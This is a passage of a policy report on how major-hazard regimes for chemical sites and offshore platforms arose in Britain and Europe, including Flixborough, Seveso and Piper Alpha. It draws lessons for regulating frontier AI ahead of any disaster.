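# Building major-hazard regulation for AI before a disaster

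## What a major-hazard regime is, and what counts as building one before a disaster

A major hazard is an activity that could kill many people or do grave damage in a single failure, even if failures are rare. Oil refineries, offshore platforms, nuclear reactors and large stores of toxic or flammable gas are the standard examples. Many countries govern such activities through a major-hazard regime, a set of binding rules that identify the activities, make each operator show a regulator that it controls the risk, and require emergency plans and incident reports.

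People usually trace these regimes to accidents. Chemical sites in Britain and Europe got their rules after Flixborough and Seveso, North Sea platforms after Piper Alpha, and large gas and chemical plants in the Australian state of Victoria after Longford.

Governments are now deciding how to regulate advanced AI, and this history can help them judge what is achievable. Some researchers, and some of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier developers), warn that such systems could one day kill as many people as an industrial disaster, or far more. AI has not yet caused a disaster of that size. If legislators only ever impose strict regimes after mass death, a regime for AI may have to wait for mass death too, and its advocates would do best to keep a draft law ready. But if some regimes were built before a disaster, advocates could learn from how that happened.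 A few AI safety laws already exist without an AI catastrophe behind them, though whether they amount to a major-hazard regime is a separate question.

### How it differs from ordinary workplace safety law

Ordinary safety law covers every employer, from bakeries to refineries. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 replaced a patchwork of detailed rules with broad goals. According to *Regulatory reform*, an article by the safety consultancy Risktec, the Act rests on the principle that "those that create risk are best placed to manage it". The Act does not require a company to prove anything to a regulator before an accident.

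A major-hazard regime protects the public and the environment as well as workers. Alun Williams, an official of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), wrote in his 1992 history *Major Hazards* that the 1984 British regulations for chemical sites were unusual among the laws his agency enforced. A substantial part of them concerned people and the environment beyond the site boundary. The ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, published a code of practice in 1991 that also covers workers, the public and the environment.

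Injury records are a fair guide to safety in a bakery, but a gas store may go forty years without an injury and then destroy a street. Its regulator therefore has to judge an argument about accidents that have not happened.

Liability law, by contrast, leaves precautions to the firm and makes it pay for the harm. Safety regulation and liability can coexist. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), an American study of pipeline and offshore rules, noted liability regimes alongside safety rules in all the countries it examined (the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway). But a company can pay damages only up to what it owns, which is one reason to regulate beforehand where a single event could cost more than the company is worth.

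### The working parts, at a gas store

A depot on the edge of a town might hold propane and butane in steel spheres, liquefied under pressure. If a fire heats a sphere, the liquid boils, the pressure climbs and the hot steel weakens. The sphere can then burst and release its contents as a fireball. Engineers call this a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion. One at Feyzin in France in 1966 killed 17 people and injured 80, according to Williams.

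A major-hazard regime first identifies the sites that pose the danger. The law lists dangerous substances and sets a threshold quantity for each, at a level where an accident could do serious harm off the site. An operator that holds more than the threshold must notify the authorities. British regulations of 1982 imposed this duty. Thresholds are crude, and budgets influence where they are set. The governments that negotiated the first European directive on chemical accidents deliberately limited its scope to avoid overstretching scarce resources, and Williams acknowledges that major accidents with off-site consequences could still occur at sites the directive did not cover.

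Next, the law names a duty holder, the person or company responsible for controlling the hazard. At the depot, that is the company running the site, even if a contractor maintains the pumps and someone else owns the gas. The duty falls on that company because it knows the plant and decides what to spend on it. Naming a duty holder also prevents everyone involved from claiming after an accident that someone else was responsible.

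The duty holder must then write a safety case, which some laws call a safety report: a written argument, with evidence, that it controls the major risks. Under the 1984 regulations the report had to describe the dangerous substances, the installation, the management system, the major accidents that could happen and the measures against them. For the depot this comes down to questions such as these:

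- which pipe joints could leak beneath a sphere;
- how fast staff could close the valves from a distance;
- whether water sprays would keep the steel cool enough;
- how far away the fireball would burn people;
- who tests the relief valves, and how often.

HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators*, written for Britain's current Control of Major Accident Hazards rules, gives operators advice on technical measures and a catalogue of past accidents, including Seveso and the 1989 explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Pasadena, Texas.

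Reports took a great deal of work, both for the manufacturers who prepared them and for HSE, which had to evaluate them. Williams recalls arguments with industry over how much detail to include, whether to calculate probabilities, and how far companies would have to fit new safety devices to old plant when a report exposed a weakness. The last concern was reasonable, because a safety case must be able to make a company spend money if it is to be more than paperwork.

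So the regulator needs the power to refuse permission or stop operations. Under a licensing system, the depot cannot open until the regulator agrees. Under a lighter system, the operator submits its report and carries on, and the regulator may order a halt if it finds serious failings. British rules for chemical sites are closer to the lighter system, since a running site can stay open without the regulator "accepting" its report. Under either system, somebody has to visit the site and check it against the report. The European Commission's 1992 proposal for a new directive included a duty on governments to carry out these inspections, along with stronger powers to prohibit dangerous activities.

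In May 1975, when no such powers existed, an MP asked what the government would do for people living beside stores of highly combustible substances. According to Hansard (1975), the record of Parliament's proceedings, the minister replied that a new committee was studying the safety and siting of major industrial premises. In the meantime, HSE was advising local authorities, which had powers to stop a site being used for a particular purpose.

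Emergency plans are needed because, as the 1984 regulations acknowledged, a site that has done everything reasonably practicable still carries a small risk of a devastating accident. The depot's operator therefore writes a plan for inside the fence and gives the county's emergency planners the technical information for a plan outside it, covering which roads to close, where fire engines can safely stand and how far to evacuate. The operator must also make sure that people within reach of an accident know the nature of the hazard and what to do in an emergency, because the county's plan doesn't help a resident who runs outside to look at the fire.

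Finally, the operator reports incidents. Near misses, which could have become disasters but did limited harm, are the awkward cases. An example is a gas leak that drifts across the yard without igniting. Whether anyone outside hears of it depends on how the law defines a reportable accident and on the operator's willingness to report it. Williams mentions a belief that major accidents had been under-reported on a large scale across Europe for ten years, and the 1992 proposal sharpened the definition to prevent this.

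Britain's Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, an expert group appointed after Flixborough, arranged most of this under three headings in its first report, in 1976. Identification meant that the operator recognises the hazard and reports it. Prevention and control meant that the operator works out the risks and consequences of accidents and chooses its precautions accordingly. Mitigation covered emergency planning, warnings to the public, mutual aid, and planning controls that keep housing away from the site. Williams finds the same scheme in the European directive and in a United Nations convention on industrial accidents, and credits British negotiators for it. He was an official of the agency concerned, so there is reason for some caution about who deserves the credit, but the structures clearly match.

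### Reactive, borrowed and anticipatory regimes

A reactive regime becomes binding after its own country has had a disaster of the kind it governs. A borrowed regime becomes binding after such a disaster abroad but before one at home. An anticipatory regime becomes binding before any such disaster has happened anywhere. If Britain had put strict duties on gas stores in 1967, after the fire at Feyzin in France but before any such fire at home, that regime would have been borrowed.

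Whether a regime was built before a disaster of its kind depends on how broadly "kind" is defined. If it covers all explosions, no regulation since the invention of gunpowder counts as anticipatory, whereas if it covers only explosions of a particular substance in a particular design of vessel, nearly every regime does. A sensible definition uses the hazard as the rules themselves define it, though some cases will still be arguable.

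Nor does it suffice to compare the year of the disaster with the year of the law. Four dates matter in each case:

- the year of the first official warning, when a public body stated that the activity could cause a disaster;
- the year a workable design existed, meaning a scheme that a regulator could have enforced had a legislature adopted it;
- the year of the defining disaster, the accident that people commonly credit with the regime;
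- the year the duties bound operators, which may fall well after the statute passed. Voluntary codes do not count.

British factory inspectors, who had been studying accidents abroad, set out their concerns about major hazards in the Chief Inspector's annual reports of 1967 and 1971. A history that begins with the explosion at Flixborough in 1974 leaves out that the government had first been warned seven years earlier.

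For AI, it matters whether a regime was designed before or after the disaster that led to its adoption. If it was designed afterward, regulators may have learned something from the accident that they could not have specified beforehand. If the design already existed, the accident supplied only the political will, and it is fair to ask whether something less terrible could have done so. Hindsight can distort this comparison, because people look for early warnings about the plants that exploded and leave similar warnings about other plants unread.

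### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists have an explanation for why a regulatory design so often becomes law only after a disaster. It starts with John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach the government's agenda. Kingdon wrote that problems "need a little push", which may come from a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. He called such pushes focusing events.

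Thomas Birkland, who went on to study disasters in particular, found Kingdon's original picture of focusing events too broad, and Birkland (2018) still argues this. Birkland's narrower 1997 definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote in full in *During Disaster*, covers sudden, relatively rare events that do harm or reveal the possibility of it. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same moment. Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will draw.

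A burst gas sphere fits every part of the definition. DeLeo and colleagues (Birkland among them) say the COVID-19 pandemic does not, because experts had expected a pandemic, it had no single location, and it unfolded over months. It still crowded Congress's agenda, but when they wrote, it had not yet produced robust lessons for similar hazards. An AI system that did its damage through many small failures would fit the definition just as badly.

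In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of these focusing events change which issues dominate a field. They can also lead interest groups to mobilise, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. The Flixborough explosion is a good example. According to the British engineering paper *Nomenclature for hazard and risk assessment*, specialists were already uneasy about the controls on hazardous plant, and after the explosion "quite suddenly the subject was on the lips of almost everyone". The paper adds that interest might have waned without further incidents and the Advisory Committee's reports.

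Getting attention for a problem is still far from getting a law passed. Kingdon's larger theory, the Multiple Streams Framework, describes three streams in politics that run more or less independently. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) covers two of them: the recognition that something is a problem for government to solve, and the development of proposals, the strongest of which are well thought out, technically viable and easy to implement. The third is politics itself, which includes who governs, what interest groups want and what officials take the public mood to be. A policy window is the period when all three line up, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis stress in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that it is often fleeting. Those Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs spend time and money tying their preferred solution to the problem of the moment.

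This is why the date of the workable design should be one of the four. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that solutions may have to exist before a problem gets attention, since attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch. They add that many windows for policy change open, but most close unused. If a gas depot explodes while a ministry has draft regulations on file, the minister can present them within weeks. Without a draft, the minister can announce an inquiry, but newspapers will have stopped covering the explosion by the time it reports.

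Disasters lead to new regulation less reliably than the usual history implies. DeLeo and colleagues cite research finding that single events tend not to create opportunities for policy change, while accumulated experience does. School shootings in the United States draw attention but seldom change the law. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, however, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Even a new law is weak evidence of learning, because many laws passed after disasters only add money to existing programmes.

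One weakness of the framework as an explanation is that it is easy to identify an open policy window once a law has passed. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis quote critics who complain that scholars use the same terms but define them differently. The framework is more useful as a list of things to look for in each case than for predicting which accident will produce a law.

### The hazards that leave no famous name

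Lists of accidents and the laws that followed them are biased because they leave out hazards that a government regulated early and that never caused a disaster. Risktec's article has a typical list, with Chernobyl, Piper Alpha, Exxon Valdez, the Texas City refinery and Deepwater Horizon among the accidents that spread the use of the safety case. The same article traces the idea to Britain's nuclear industry and an Act of 1965, and mentions no accident there. But this isn't a clear example of regulating before an accident, because a reactor at Windscale in the north of England had caught fire in 1957.

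A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a country faces twenty comparable hazards. It regulates ten of them early, and none of those ten ever causes a disaster. It ignores the other ten, five of which cause disasters and are then regulated. Someone who starts from the famous disasters and looks up what followed will find five regimes, all reactive. But the country has fifteen regimes, and it built ten of them without waiting for a disaster.

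The remedy is to choose cases by what governments attempted, regardless of the outcome. Fehsenfeld (2021) did this on a small scale for forward-looking policy, with four case studies of efforts in the United States Congress, including failures, and describes them as exploratory. Fehsenfeld also reports a 2011 study by Jacobs of ten pension decisions in four countries, in many of which governments imposed near-term costs on voters for the sake of stability decades later. Pensions don't carry the risk of a sudden accident, so this is weak evidence about chemical plants, but it is evidence against the idea that democracies never act ahead of trouble.

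A corresponding bias can make regulators look too effective. The ten quiet hazards in the example may never have been very dangerous, in which case the early rules prevented nothing. Disasters are too rare for us to tell from the record. The National Academies' committee included a heading on the difficulty of assessing whether rules prevent catastrophes in each of its case studies, and declined to compare how well the regimes worked. A single sound case of an anticipatory regime would refute the claim that such rules only ever follow mass death, but a legislator could not work out the odds from one case.

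## Flixborough and Seveso: the rules for chemical sites in Britain and Europe

On 1 June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, Lincolnshire, killed 28 people. Britain's rules for chemical sites followed in 1982 and 1984, but official warnings had begun in 1967. In 1972 a government committee had proposed a special unit to deal with the danger, and a Bill with the necessary powers was already before Parliament when the explosion happened.

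### What officials knew before June 1974

In the 1967 annual report of the Factory Inspectorate, which enforced safety law in British workplaces, the Chief Inspector drew attention to the danger that large chemical plants posed to the public. *Developments in the Control of Major Hazards*, a December 1984 paper by Barrell, an official in HSE's Major Hazards Assessment Unit, explains the concern. Companies had built bigger plants since the war to cut costs, each plant held more hazardous material, and many stood close to housing.

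According to *Flixborough*, Turney's 2014 article for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, the capacity of some hydrocarbon plants rose tenfold in the twenty years before 1975. The Inspectorate responded by hiring a few specialist chemical inspectors and keeping them at headquarters to support its local staff, according to Eves's history *Two steps forward, one step back*, which draws on the author's years as an inspector.

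These specialists had little law to enforce. The Factories Acts dealt mostly with physical conditions such as machine guards, ventilation and lighting. As late as May 1975, Harold Walker, a junior employment minister, told MPs he was "astonished" to learn that no regulations covered pressurised processes like the one at Flixborough (Hansard, 1975).

Reform began for other reasons. According to *Why Robens?* (Ashton, 2022), about 1,000 people a year were dying at work, half a million were being injured, and reported accidents had risen through the early 1960s. In May 1970 the employment secretary, Barbara Castle, appointed a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the whole system of workplace safety. She also asked it to consider how to protect the public from industrial hazards.

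Four years earlier a coal waste tip belonging to Robens's own organisation had collapsed on the Welsh village of Aberfan, killing 116 children and 28 adults. Aberfan may have helped to bring public safety into the committee's remit, though Ashton's account of the committee's origins stresses the accident figures and the tangle of old laws. Aberfan was a different kind of disaster from a chemical explosion, so the later chemical rules should not be counted as a response to it.

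The committee reported in 1972. It criticised lawmakers for answering one tragedy at a time, and wrote that "the safety system must look to future possibilities as well as to past experience". Most of the report concerned everyday injuries, but two chapters dealt with large-scale dangers to the public. The committee proposed:

- a comprehensive regime of central control over the manufacture, storage and use of intrinsically dangerous substances, partly through licensing;
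- a special "major hazards" unit within a single national inspectorate, to enforce that regime;
- a standing advisory committee on explosive and flammable substances;
- an explicit duty on local authorities to consider public safety in every planning application, and to consult the inspectorate when in doubt.

The committee found the existing planning arrangements "full of loopholes". A company could sometimes switch a site to a more dangerous use without needing planning permission, and builders could put new houses next to an old plant.

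In 1972 the Department of the Environment sent local authorities a circular that defined a major hazard and urged them to consult the Factory Inspectorate about any proposed installation that might cause one. A warning list of substances that could be very dangerous when stored in certain quantities appeared the same year. The Robens committee called the list important "and in our view overdue". The circular was only advice, and it concerned new applications. Walker said in 1975 that consultation had improved since the circular went out, especially since Flixborough. According to Barrell, planning authorities began consulting HSE in significant numbers in 1976.

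Parts of industry were ahead of the law. Turney writes that ICI, the largest British chemical company, was already running hazard and operability studies when it designed new plant. In these studies a team works through a process stage by stage, looking for avoidable risks. European chemical engineers held their first symposium on loss prevention in May 1974. One paper at the symposium examined a 1968 explosion at a Shell refinery in Rotterdam, caused when a cloud of escaped vapour ignited. Flixborough exploded in the same way a few days after the symposium.

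### The Bill that was already in Parliament

Two years passed between the Robens report and an Act, mostly because government departments were fighting over which of them would lose their inspectors. Michael Foot, who became employment secretary in March 1974, called this "a first-class Whitehall row". A Conservative Bill of January 1974 was lost when Parliament dissolved the following month (Commercial Motor, *An outline of the new law*). Foot presented a similar Bill on 21 March. Its long title already covered risks to people other than workers and the keeping and use of dangerous substances (Hansard, 1974).

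When Foot opened the Commons debate on 3 April, he relied on the everyday toll of deaths, injuries and lost working days. He mentioned new dangers "in the neighbourhood of factories" only in passing.

Eight weeks before Flixborough, the government was asking MPs to set up a new regulator with power to license dangerous sites and make regulations for them. It did so because of ordinary accidents, and it had no regulations for chemical plants ready. The Health and Safety at Work Act received royal assent on 31 July 1974, according to the Institute of Employment Rights' *Health and Safety Act celebrates 40 year anniversary as Coalition repeal advances* (2014). Turney lists the Act among the things that followed Flixborough, which is correct chronologically. But Ashton reports that it differed only in minor ways from the Bill of January 1974, and that the main point of dispute was worker involvement.

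### The explosion

The works belonged to Nypro, which Dutch State Mines and the National Coal Board owned jointly. The plant made caprolactam, which is used to make nylon. In one stage, air reacted with cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, in a row of six large reactors. The cyclohexane was at 155°C, well above its normal boiling point, and only pressure kept it liquid. If a large hole opened, much of the cyclohexane would turn to vapour at once.

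On 27 March 1974 staff found the fifth reactor leaking through a crack in its steel wall. The crack was 1.8 metres long, Turney writes. To keep production going, the managers decided to remove the reactor and connect the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. The two connections were at different heights, so the 20-inch pipe had a bend at each end, and flexible metal bellows joined it to the reactors. Workers made the pipe on site and propped it on scaffolding. Nobody drew a plan, calculated the forces on the pipe or tested it under pressure. The post of works engineer, previously held by a mechanical engineer, was vacant. The senior managers were chemical engineers and thought the job was routine plumbing.

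The plant ran like this for two months. On the afternoon of Saturday 1 June, while staff were restarting it after another repair, the pipe gave way and many tons of cyclohexane escaped. The cloud ignited and exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The explosion killed 28 people, and HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* gives 36 injured on the site and 53 reported injured outside it. Eighteen of the dead were in the control room, where the windows shattered and the roof fell in. The main office block was empty because it was a weekend, and more people would have died on a working day. According to Williams, the blast damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories.

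The official Court of Inquiry blamed the temporary pipe. HSE says in its summary that a fire on a smaller pipe nearby may have broken the temporary pipe, but the court examined that explanation and thought it highly improbable. The court found no unacceptable risk in the plant's original design and construction. Its main recommendation was that companies should design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standard as the original plant.

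Engineers learned from the accident that plant changes need a formal system of checks. Turney traces the first published call for such a system to a bulletin from the months after the explosion, and thinks that the system, together with sound design, "would almost certainly have prevented the disaster". Engineers also learned from the deaths in the control room that such rooms needed better protection. Before 1974, designers did not generally allow for a vapour explosion of this size when they placed and built control rooms, and many companies then rebuilt theirs to withstand a blast. Neither lesson was fully learned. Turney blames poorly controlled changes for later accidents at British refineries in 1994 and 2001, by which time chemical sites had been writing safety reports for years.

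### Four weeks and fifteen years

On 27 June 1974, 26 days after the explosion, Foot told the Commons that he was appointing a committee of experts on large plants to consider whether some of the plants should need a licence. He was also setting up an organisation within his department to deal with major hazards, and according to Hansard he said that "we do not intend to wait upon the new legislation". The House of Lords debated the Bill at second reading the same day. By August, Commercial Motor, a trade magazine for hauliers, was saying that the death toll had "concentrated the minds of politicians".

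Barrell also thought that Flixborough did more than any other event to focus the attention of those involved, changed how the public saw large industrial plants, and "produced a 'political' will for control". The best evidence for his view is the specialist unit, which Robens had recommended in 1972 and Foot announced less than four weeks after the explosion.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Eves writes that the Factory Inspectorate had formed a Major Hazards Branch before HSE opened in January 1975, but doesn't say whether this was before or after the explosion. Myers (2022), in *Unravelling the maze*, treats both the unit and the expert committee as results of Robens's recommendation, with Flixborough as "further encouragement". Still, Foot announced that he was immediately setting up an organisation, which suggests that no adequate one existed.

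Binding duties on operators took far longer, partly because the government did not know where the dangerous sites were. In April 1975, according to Hansard, an MP asked how many such sites there were and how many stored liquefied petroleum gas. Walker replied that 184 factories in Great Britain stored at least 100 tons of the gas, but that nobody had a precise total because some stores had fallen outside the laws the old inspectorates enforced.

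The expert committee became the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. Walker said it would draw up general guidelines and would not examine individual sites. He also said its first report would be delayed because it needed time to study the Court of Inquiry's findings. That report, in 1976, contained a list of substances and threshold quantities, and the three-part scheme of identification, prevention and mitigation that later rules are based on. The committee reported again in 1979 and 1984. *The Development of UK and European Major Hazards Legislation* (De Cort, 1994), written as Europe prepared to revise its rules, still described the committee's work as the basis of the approach then in use.

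While the committee sat, HSE was dealing with a case at Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where a company wanted to add a refinery to an existing cluster of hazardous sites. No accident there had prompted the case. Canvey's MP, Sir Bernard Braine, had been pressing ministers about the danger, and after Flixborough he pointed out that a main gas pipeline and a main oil pipeline ran side by side between the sea wall and the proposed refinery.

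A public inquiry under planning law considered the refinery, and HSE gave expert evidence, which Eves calls HSE's first contribution to a local planning decision. HSE's specialists then developed methods for estimating how likely serious accidents were and how many people outside the site they might harm. Barrell calls the two reports on Canvey "seminal" for this kind of risk assessment. Planners later made similar surveys a condition of permission to build at Mossmorran in Scotland. HSE did the Canvey work before any disaster on the island, but without Flixborough it might never have had the staff or the authority to do it.

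Barrell describes how HSE's advice to planners made it unpopular. Critics accused HSE of blighting land, embarrassing companies that wanted to be seen as good neighbours and damaging the morale of people who lived nearby. HSE at first advised against building anywhere within a wide zone around each plant, then gradually narrowed the zones as it learned to estimate the risk. When a regulator warns about an accident that hasn't happened, people can see the warning lower the value of their land, but they can't see the benefit if the advice works.

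The first regulations for operators, the notification rules of 1982, took effect in 1983, and about 1,750 sites notified HSE. HSE passed the information to local authorities and the emergency services. At about the same time, changes in planning law required local authorities to consult HSE, as Robens had asked in 1972.

The government planned to follow this with Hazard Survey Regulations, which would have required a site holding ten times the threshold to send HSE a detailed survey of its dangers and precautions. The European Community's 1982 directive overtook the plan, and Britain implemented the directive through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations of 1984, which required safety cases and emergency plans. They applied in full to about 250 sites with the largest stocks and to about 1,000 more that held smaller amounts of very toxic, flammable or explosive materials.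 A new site had to meet the requirements at least three months before it opened, while existing sites had longer. The table uses the dates that Barrell gave in December 1984, when they could still have changed, and rounds the intervals to the nearest year.

| Duty for existing sites | Start date | Years after the 1967 warning | Years after Flixborough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify HSE of the site | 1983 | 16 | 9 |
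| Prepare an on-site emergency plan | April 1985 | 18 | 11 |
| Off-site emergency plan, by the local authority | October 1985 | 18 | 11 |
| Inform people living nearby | January 1986 | 19 | 12 |
| Submit a safety case | January 1989 | 22 | 15 |

Only the general duties of the 1974 Act came quickly. The Act was fully in force from 1 April 1975, ten months after the explosion, and required employers to protect the public as well as their workers. Robens had complained that factory regulations took an average of five years from first draft to law, and that one set had taken a "manifestly absurd" fifteen. Existing chemical sites did not have to show in writing that they were safe until almost fifteen years after the explosion, though that period is counted from the disaster rather than from a first draft.

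Barrell wondered whether 1,000 safety cases from the smaller sites justified the effort, and pointed out that 24 tonnes of butane is hardly safer than 26 tonnes, which might bring a site under the rules. HSE lacked some of the expertise it needed and was paying the Atomic Energy Authority about £730,000 a year for work equivalent to 17 full-time staff. Passing a safety-case law is therefore only part of a legislature's job, because someone has to be able to assess the cases.

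### Seveso and the European directive

In July 1976 a chemical reaction ran out of control at a works in Seveso, northern Italy, that was making a chemical for pesticides. A cloud containing a highly toxic dioxin escaped and drifted towards Milan. According to Williams, it contaminated almost 2,000 hectares and led to the deaths of more than 70,000 animals. His summary lists no human deaths. Seveso counts as a disaster in this report because of the grave damage it did, and the dioxin made it more notorious than many deadlier accidents. By 1984, Barrell observed, the town's name had entered the general vocabulary.

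Earlier accidents had also increased the pressure for regulation. Besides the fire at Feyzin in France, Williams lists an accident at Beek in the Netherlands, where escaping propylene killed 14 people in 1975. The European Commission announced that it would propose a directive, a type of European law that sets out what member governments must achieve and leaves them to pass the detailed rules. The Community adopted it in 1982, six years after Seveso, and people have called it the Seveso directive ever since.

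British officials set out to make the directive resemble their own plans as closely as possible, and Barrell and Myers, who both worked for HSE, agree with Williams that Britain had a large influence on it. The dates give them some support, because the Advisory Committee published its scheme six years before the Community adopted the directive. The directive also influenced Britain, which gave up its own Hazard Survey Regulations and in 1984 made rules that covered damage to the environment, including a duty to report it. This environmental coverage was probably Seveso's clearest effect on the British rules, since the British scheme had begun as a response to an explosion. Barrell asked whether environmental matters belonged in the directive.

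The Community amended the directive twice in its first six years. In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant at Bhopal in India and killed or injured many thousands of people. In response, an amendment of 1987 revised some of the threshold quantities. In 1986 a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel in Switzerland showed how much pollution stored chemicals could cause, and an amendment of 1988 brought far more storage sites under the rules. Both disasters happened outside the Community, where the directive did not apply. After a foreign accident, it is much easier to adjust an existing regime with a list of thresholds than to create a new one.

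A deeper revision went slowly, without a new disaster to prompt it. Britain pressed for one for years, arguing that the directive was badly worded and its lists of substances too complex. The Commission agreed but did little until 1989, when the Council of Ministers took up a French proposal to add controls on land use. In 1992 Williams expected the new directive in early 1993, and in 1994 De Cort expected it in 1995. The Community adopted it in 1996, and British regulations followed in 1999. Eves attributes this second directive to Bhopal, but it came twelve years after that disaster, so Bhopal was at best a distant cause.

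### Countries without a disaster of their own

The accidents that Williams cites happened in Britain, France, the Netherlands and Italy. For these countries the directive was reactive, because each had a disaster before the duties applied. But the Community had ten members in 1982, and the directive bound Belgium, Denmark, West Germany, Greece, Ireland and Luxembourg equally.

A country's absence from Williams's list does not prove that it had avoided a disaster. West Germany, for example, had a huge chemical industry with serious accidents in its past, and belongs with the reactive group. Luxembourg is the most likely example of a member that had had no comparable accident, and any such member borrowed the regime. So did countries that joined the Community later without having had such a disaster, because they had to adopt its existing laws.

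Because the rules came through a treaty, a government that had seen no explosion at home did not need to persuade its voters that one was likely, as it might have if its parliament had acted alone in response to a neighbour's accident. It could tell them that European law required the rules and that companies elsewhere in the Community had to meet them too.

It is harder to tell whether the borrowed rules worked. Officials from the member states met in Brussels three or four times a year and discussed, among other things, how some governments had "failed to implement" the directive and whether they had proper inspections. After ten years the Commission was dissatisfied with how much standards still varied. Williams does not name these governments, so it is impossible to say whether the countries without a disaster were the worst. He was also writing for an agency that considered its own inspections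 a model for the others.

### The parts that existed before Flixborough

Britain's regime for chemical sites is reactive by the definitions used here, because no operator had a specific major-hazard duty until after 28 people had died at Flixborough. But part of the regime was designed before the disaster. By June 1974, officials and the Robens committee had worked out mainly the government's side of it: a single regulator, a specialist unit, expert advice, a list of dangerous quantities, consultation on planning, and legal powers to make regulations and issue licences. The Bill also contained a general duty on employers to protect the public.

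Most of the operator's specific duties came later. Between 1976 and 1984, the Advisory Committee and HSE developed the duty to notify a site, the safety case, the emergency plans and the information for neighbours. Robens had asked for central control of dangerous substances and some licensing, but nothing in Ashton's detailed account of the 1972 report resembles a written demonstration of safety. That idea already existed in the nuclear industry, so chemical regulators could have learned of it without an explosion. They did learn from Flixborough to check every modification, and Seveso did much to shape the environmental duties.

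Britain could therefore have had a workable version of the regime it eventually adopted in 1976 at the earliest, two years after the disaster. Before the disaster, it could have adopted a cruder version that licensed sites holding more than the quantities on the 1972 list. This might have saved some of the people in the control room if an inspector had questioned the room's location, though few engineers were doing so at the time. It would probably not have prevented the accident. Nypro would have applied to license a plant that the Court of Inquiry later judged well designed, and unless the licence also controlled modifications, the company could still have installed the temporary pipe two months before the explosion without anyone outside knowing.

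## Piper Alpha: safety cases for North Sea platforms

By the end of 1984 Britain had a law that required safety cases from chemical sites with the largest stocks of dangerous substances. The law did not cover the oil and gas platforms off its coast. On 6 July 1988 one of those platforms, Piper Alpha, exploded and burned, and 167 men died.

Platforms handle hydrocarbons much like those in an onshore gas terminal, sometimes at higher pressure, but in far less space. *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases* (Mansfield, 1992) describes a platform as a hotel, heliport, dock, refinery, pipeline terminal, power station and drilling unit on one island, often smaller than a football field. Because the crew live there, they are exposed to its hazards for about 4,000 hours a year, compared with 2,000 for an onshore worker. In an emergency, their only escape may be into the sea.

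### What went wrong on the platform

Occidental, an American oil company, ran Piper Alpha and relied on a permit-to-work system, in which each new shift learns from written permits what equipment is out of service. Maintenance workers had removed a valve and not yet replaced it, and the permits and the handover between shifts failed. Condensate, a flammable liquid that separates out of natural gas, leaked in the gas compression module and exploded. According to Oil & Gas Journal (1990), the explosion cut the main power supply and disabled the control room. Fires then spread and destroyed the platform.

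A Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, led the public inquiry. When the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented the findings to the Commons in November 1990, he said the underlying causes were failures of communication and weak management control (Hansard (1990)). Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, added that life rafts had not inflated, that someone had switched the automatic fire pumps to manual, and that pipelines had kept feeding gas to the fire. Cullen thought significantly fewer people might have died in the living quarters if someone had told them to get out by any means they could.

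The permit system had already failed in a 1987 accident that killed a worker. The Department of Energy investigated, and a court fined Occidental. Dobson said the company had not changed its arrangements afterwards. The Department had also inspected the platform regularly and found other deficiencies, but Cullen thought it paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety as a whole.

### Why the 1984 regulations stopped at the coast

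The offshore industry already had its own safety laws. In 1965 a drilling rig called Sea Gem collapsed in the North Sea, and the inquiry's findings led to the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act of 1971. Barrell (1992) explains in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that this Act put a manager in charge of safety on each installation, with powers like those of a ship's master. Ministers then issued separate sets of detailed regulations on construction, emergency procedures, operational safety and other subjects. A company had to comply with each set, but it did not have to explain how a fire in one part of a platform might spread to the rest.

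Parliament had legislated for platforms three years before Flixborough and given them their own regulator. Responsibility was later divided between the Departments of Energy and Trade and the Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE. In September 1978 the Labour government asked a committee under J. H. Burgoyne, a consultant and visiting professor of industrial safety, to review the Department of Energy's rules. Its members included two consultants to the oil industry, the managing director of Lloyd's Register of Shipping and two trade union officials. The committee met 40 times in about a year and made 62 recommendations, including better safety assessments during the design and construction of installations (Hansard (1980)).

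The whole committee wanted a single lead agency. The majority chose the petroleum engineering division of the Department of Energy. The two union officials, R. Lyons and J. Miller, wrote a note of dissent in favour of HSE, arguing that a department that sponsors an industry may have a conflict of interest if it also polices the industry's safety.

The Conservative government that received the report sided with the majority. Hamish Gray, the energy minister, told MPs in November 1980 that offshore operations were "unlike anything encountered on land". Few people in government understood them, he said, and the inspectors needed to work beside the Department's experts on oil reservoirs. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, replied that the same experts could just as well work for another organisation. Ten years later the government moved the specialists to HSE, which suggests that Dalyell was right.

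The Department took effective charge on 16 February 1981, with four inspectors seconded from HSE, according to Hansard's *Offshore safety* (1981). The Health and Safety Commission would still advise on policy, but it would rely on the Department's petroleum engineers for advice on everything except diving. HSE was meanwhile developing the safety case for chemical plants, and had little say offshore. The offshore industry "had been insulated" from the idea, according to *Safety Cases* (2002) by Wilkinson, then an official in the Australian government's offshore safety section.

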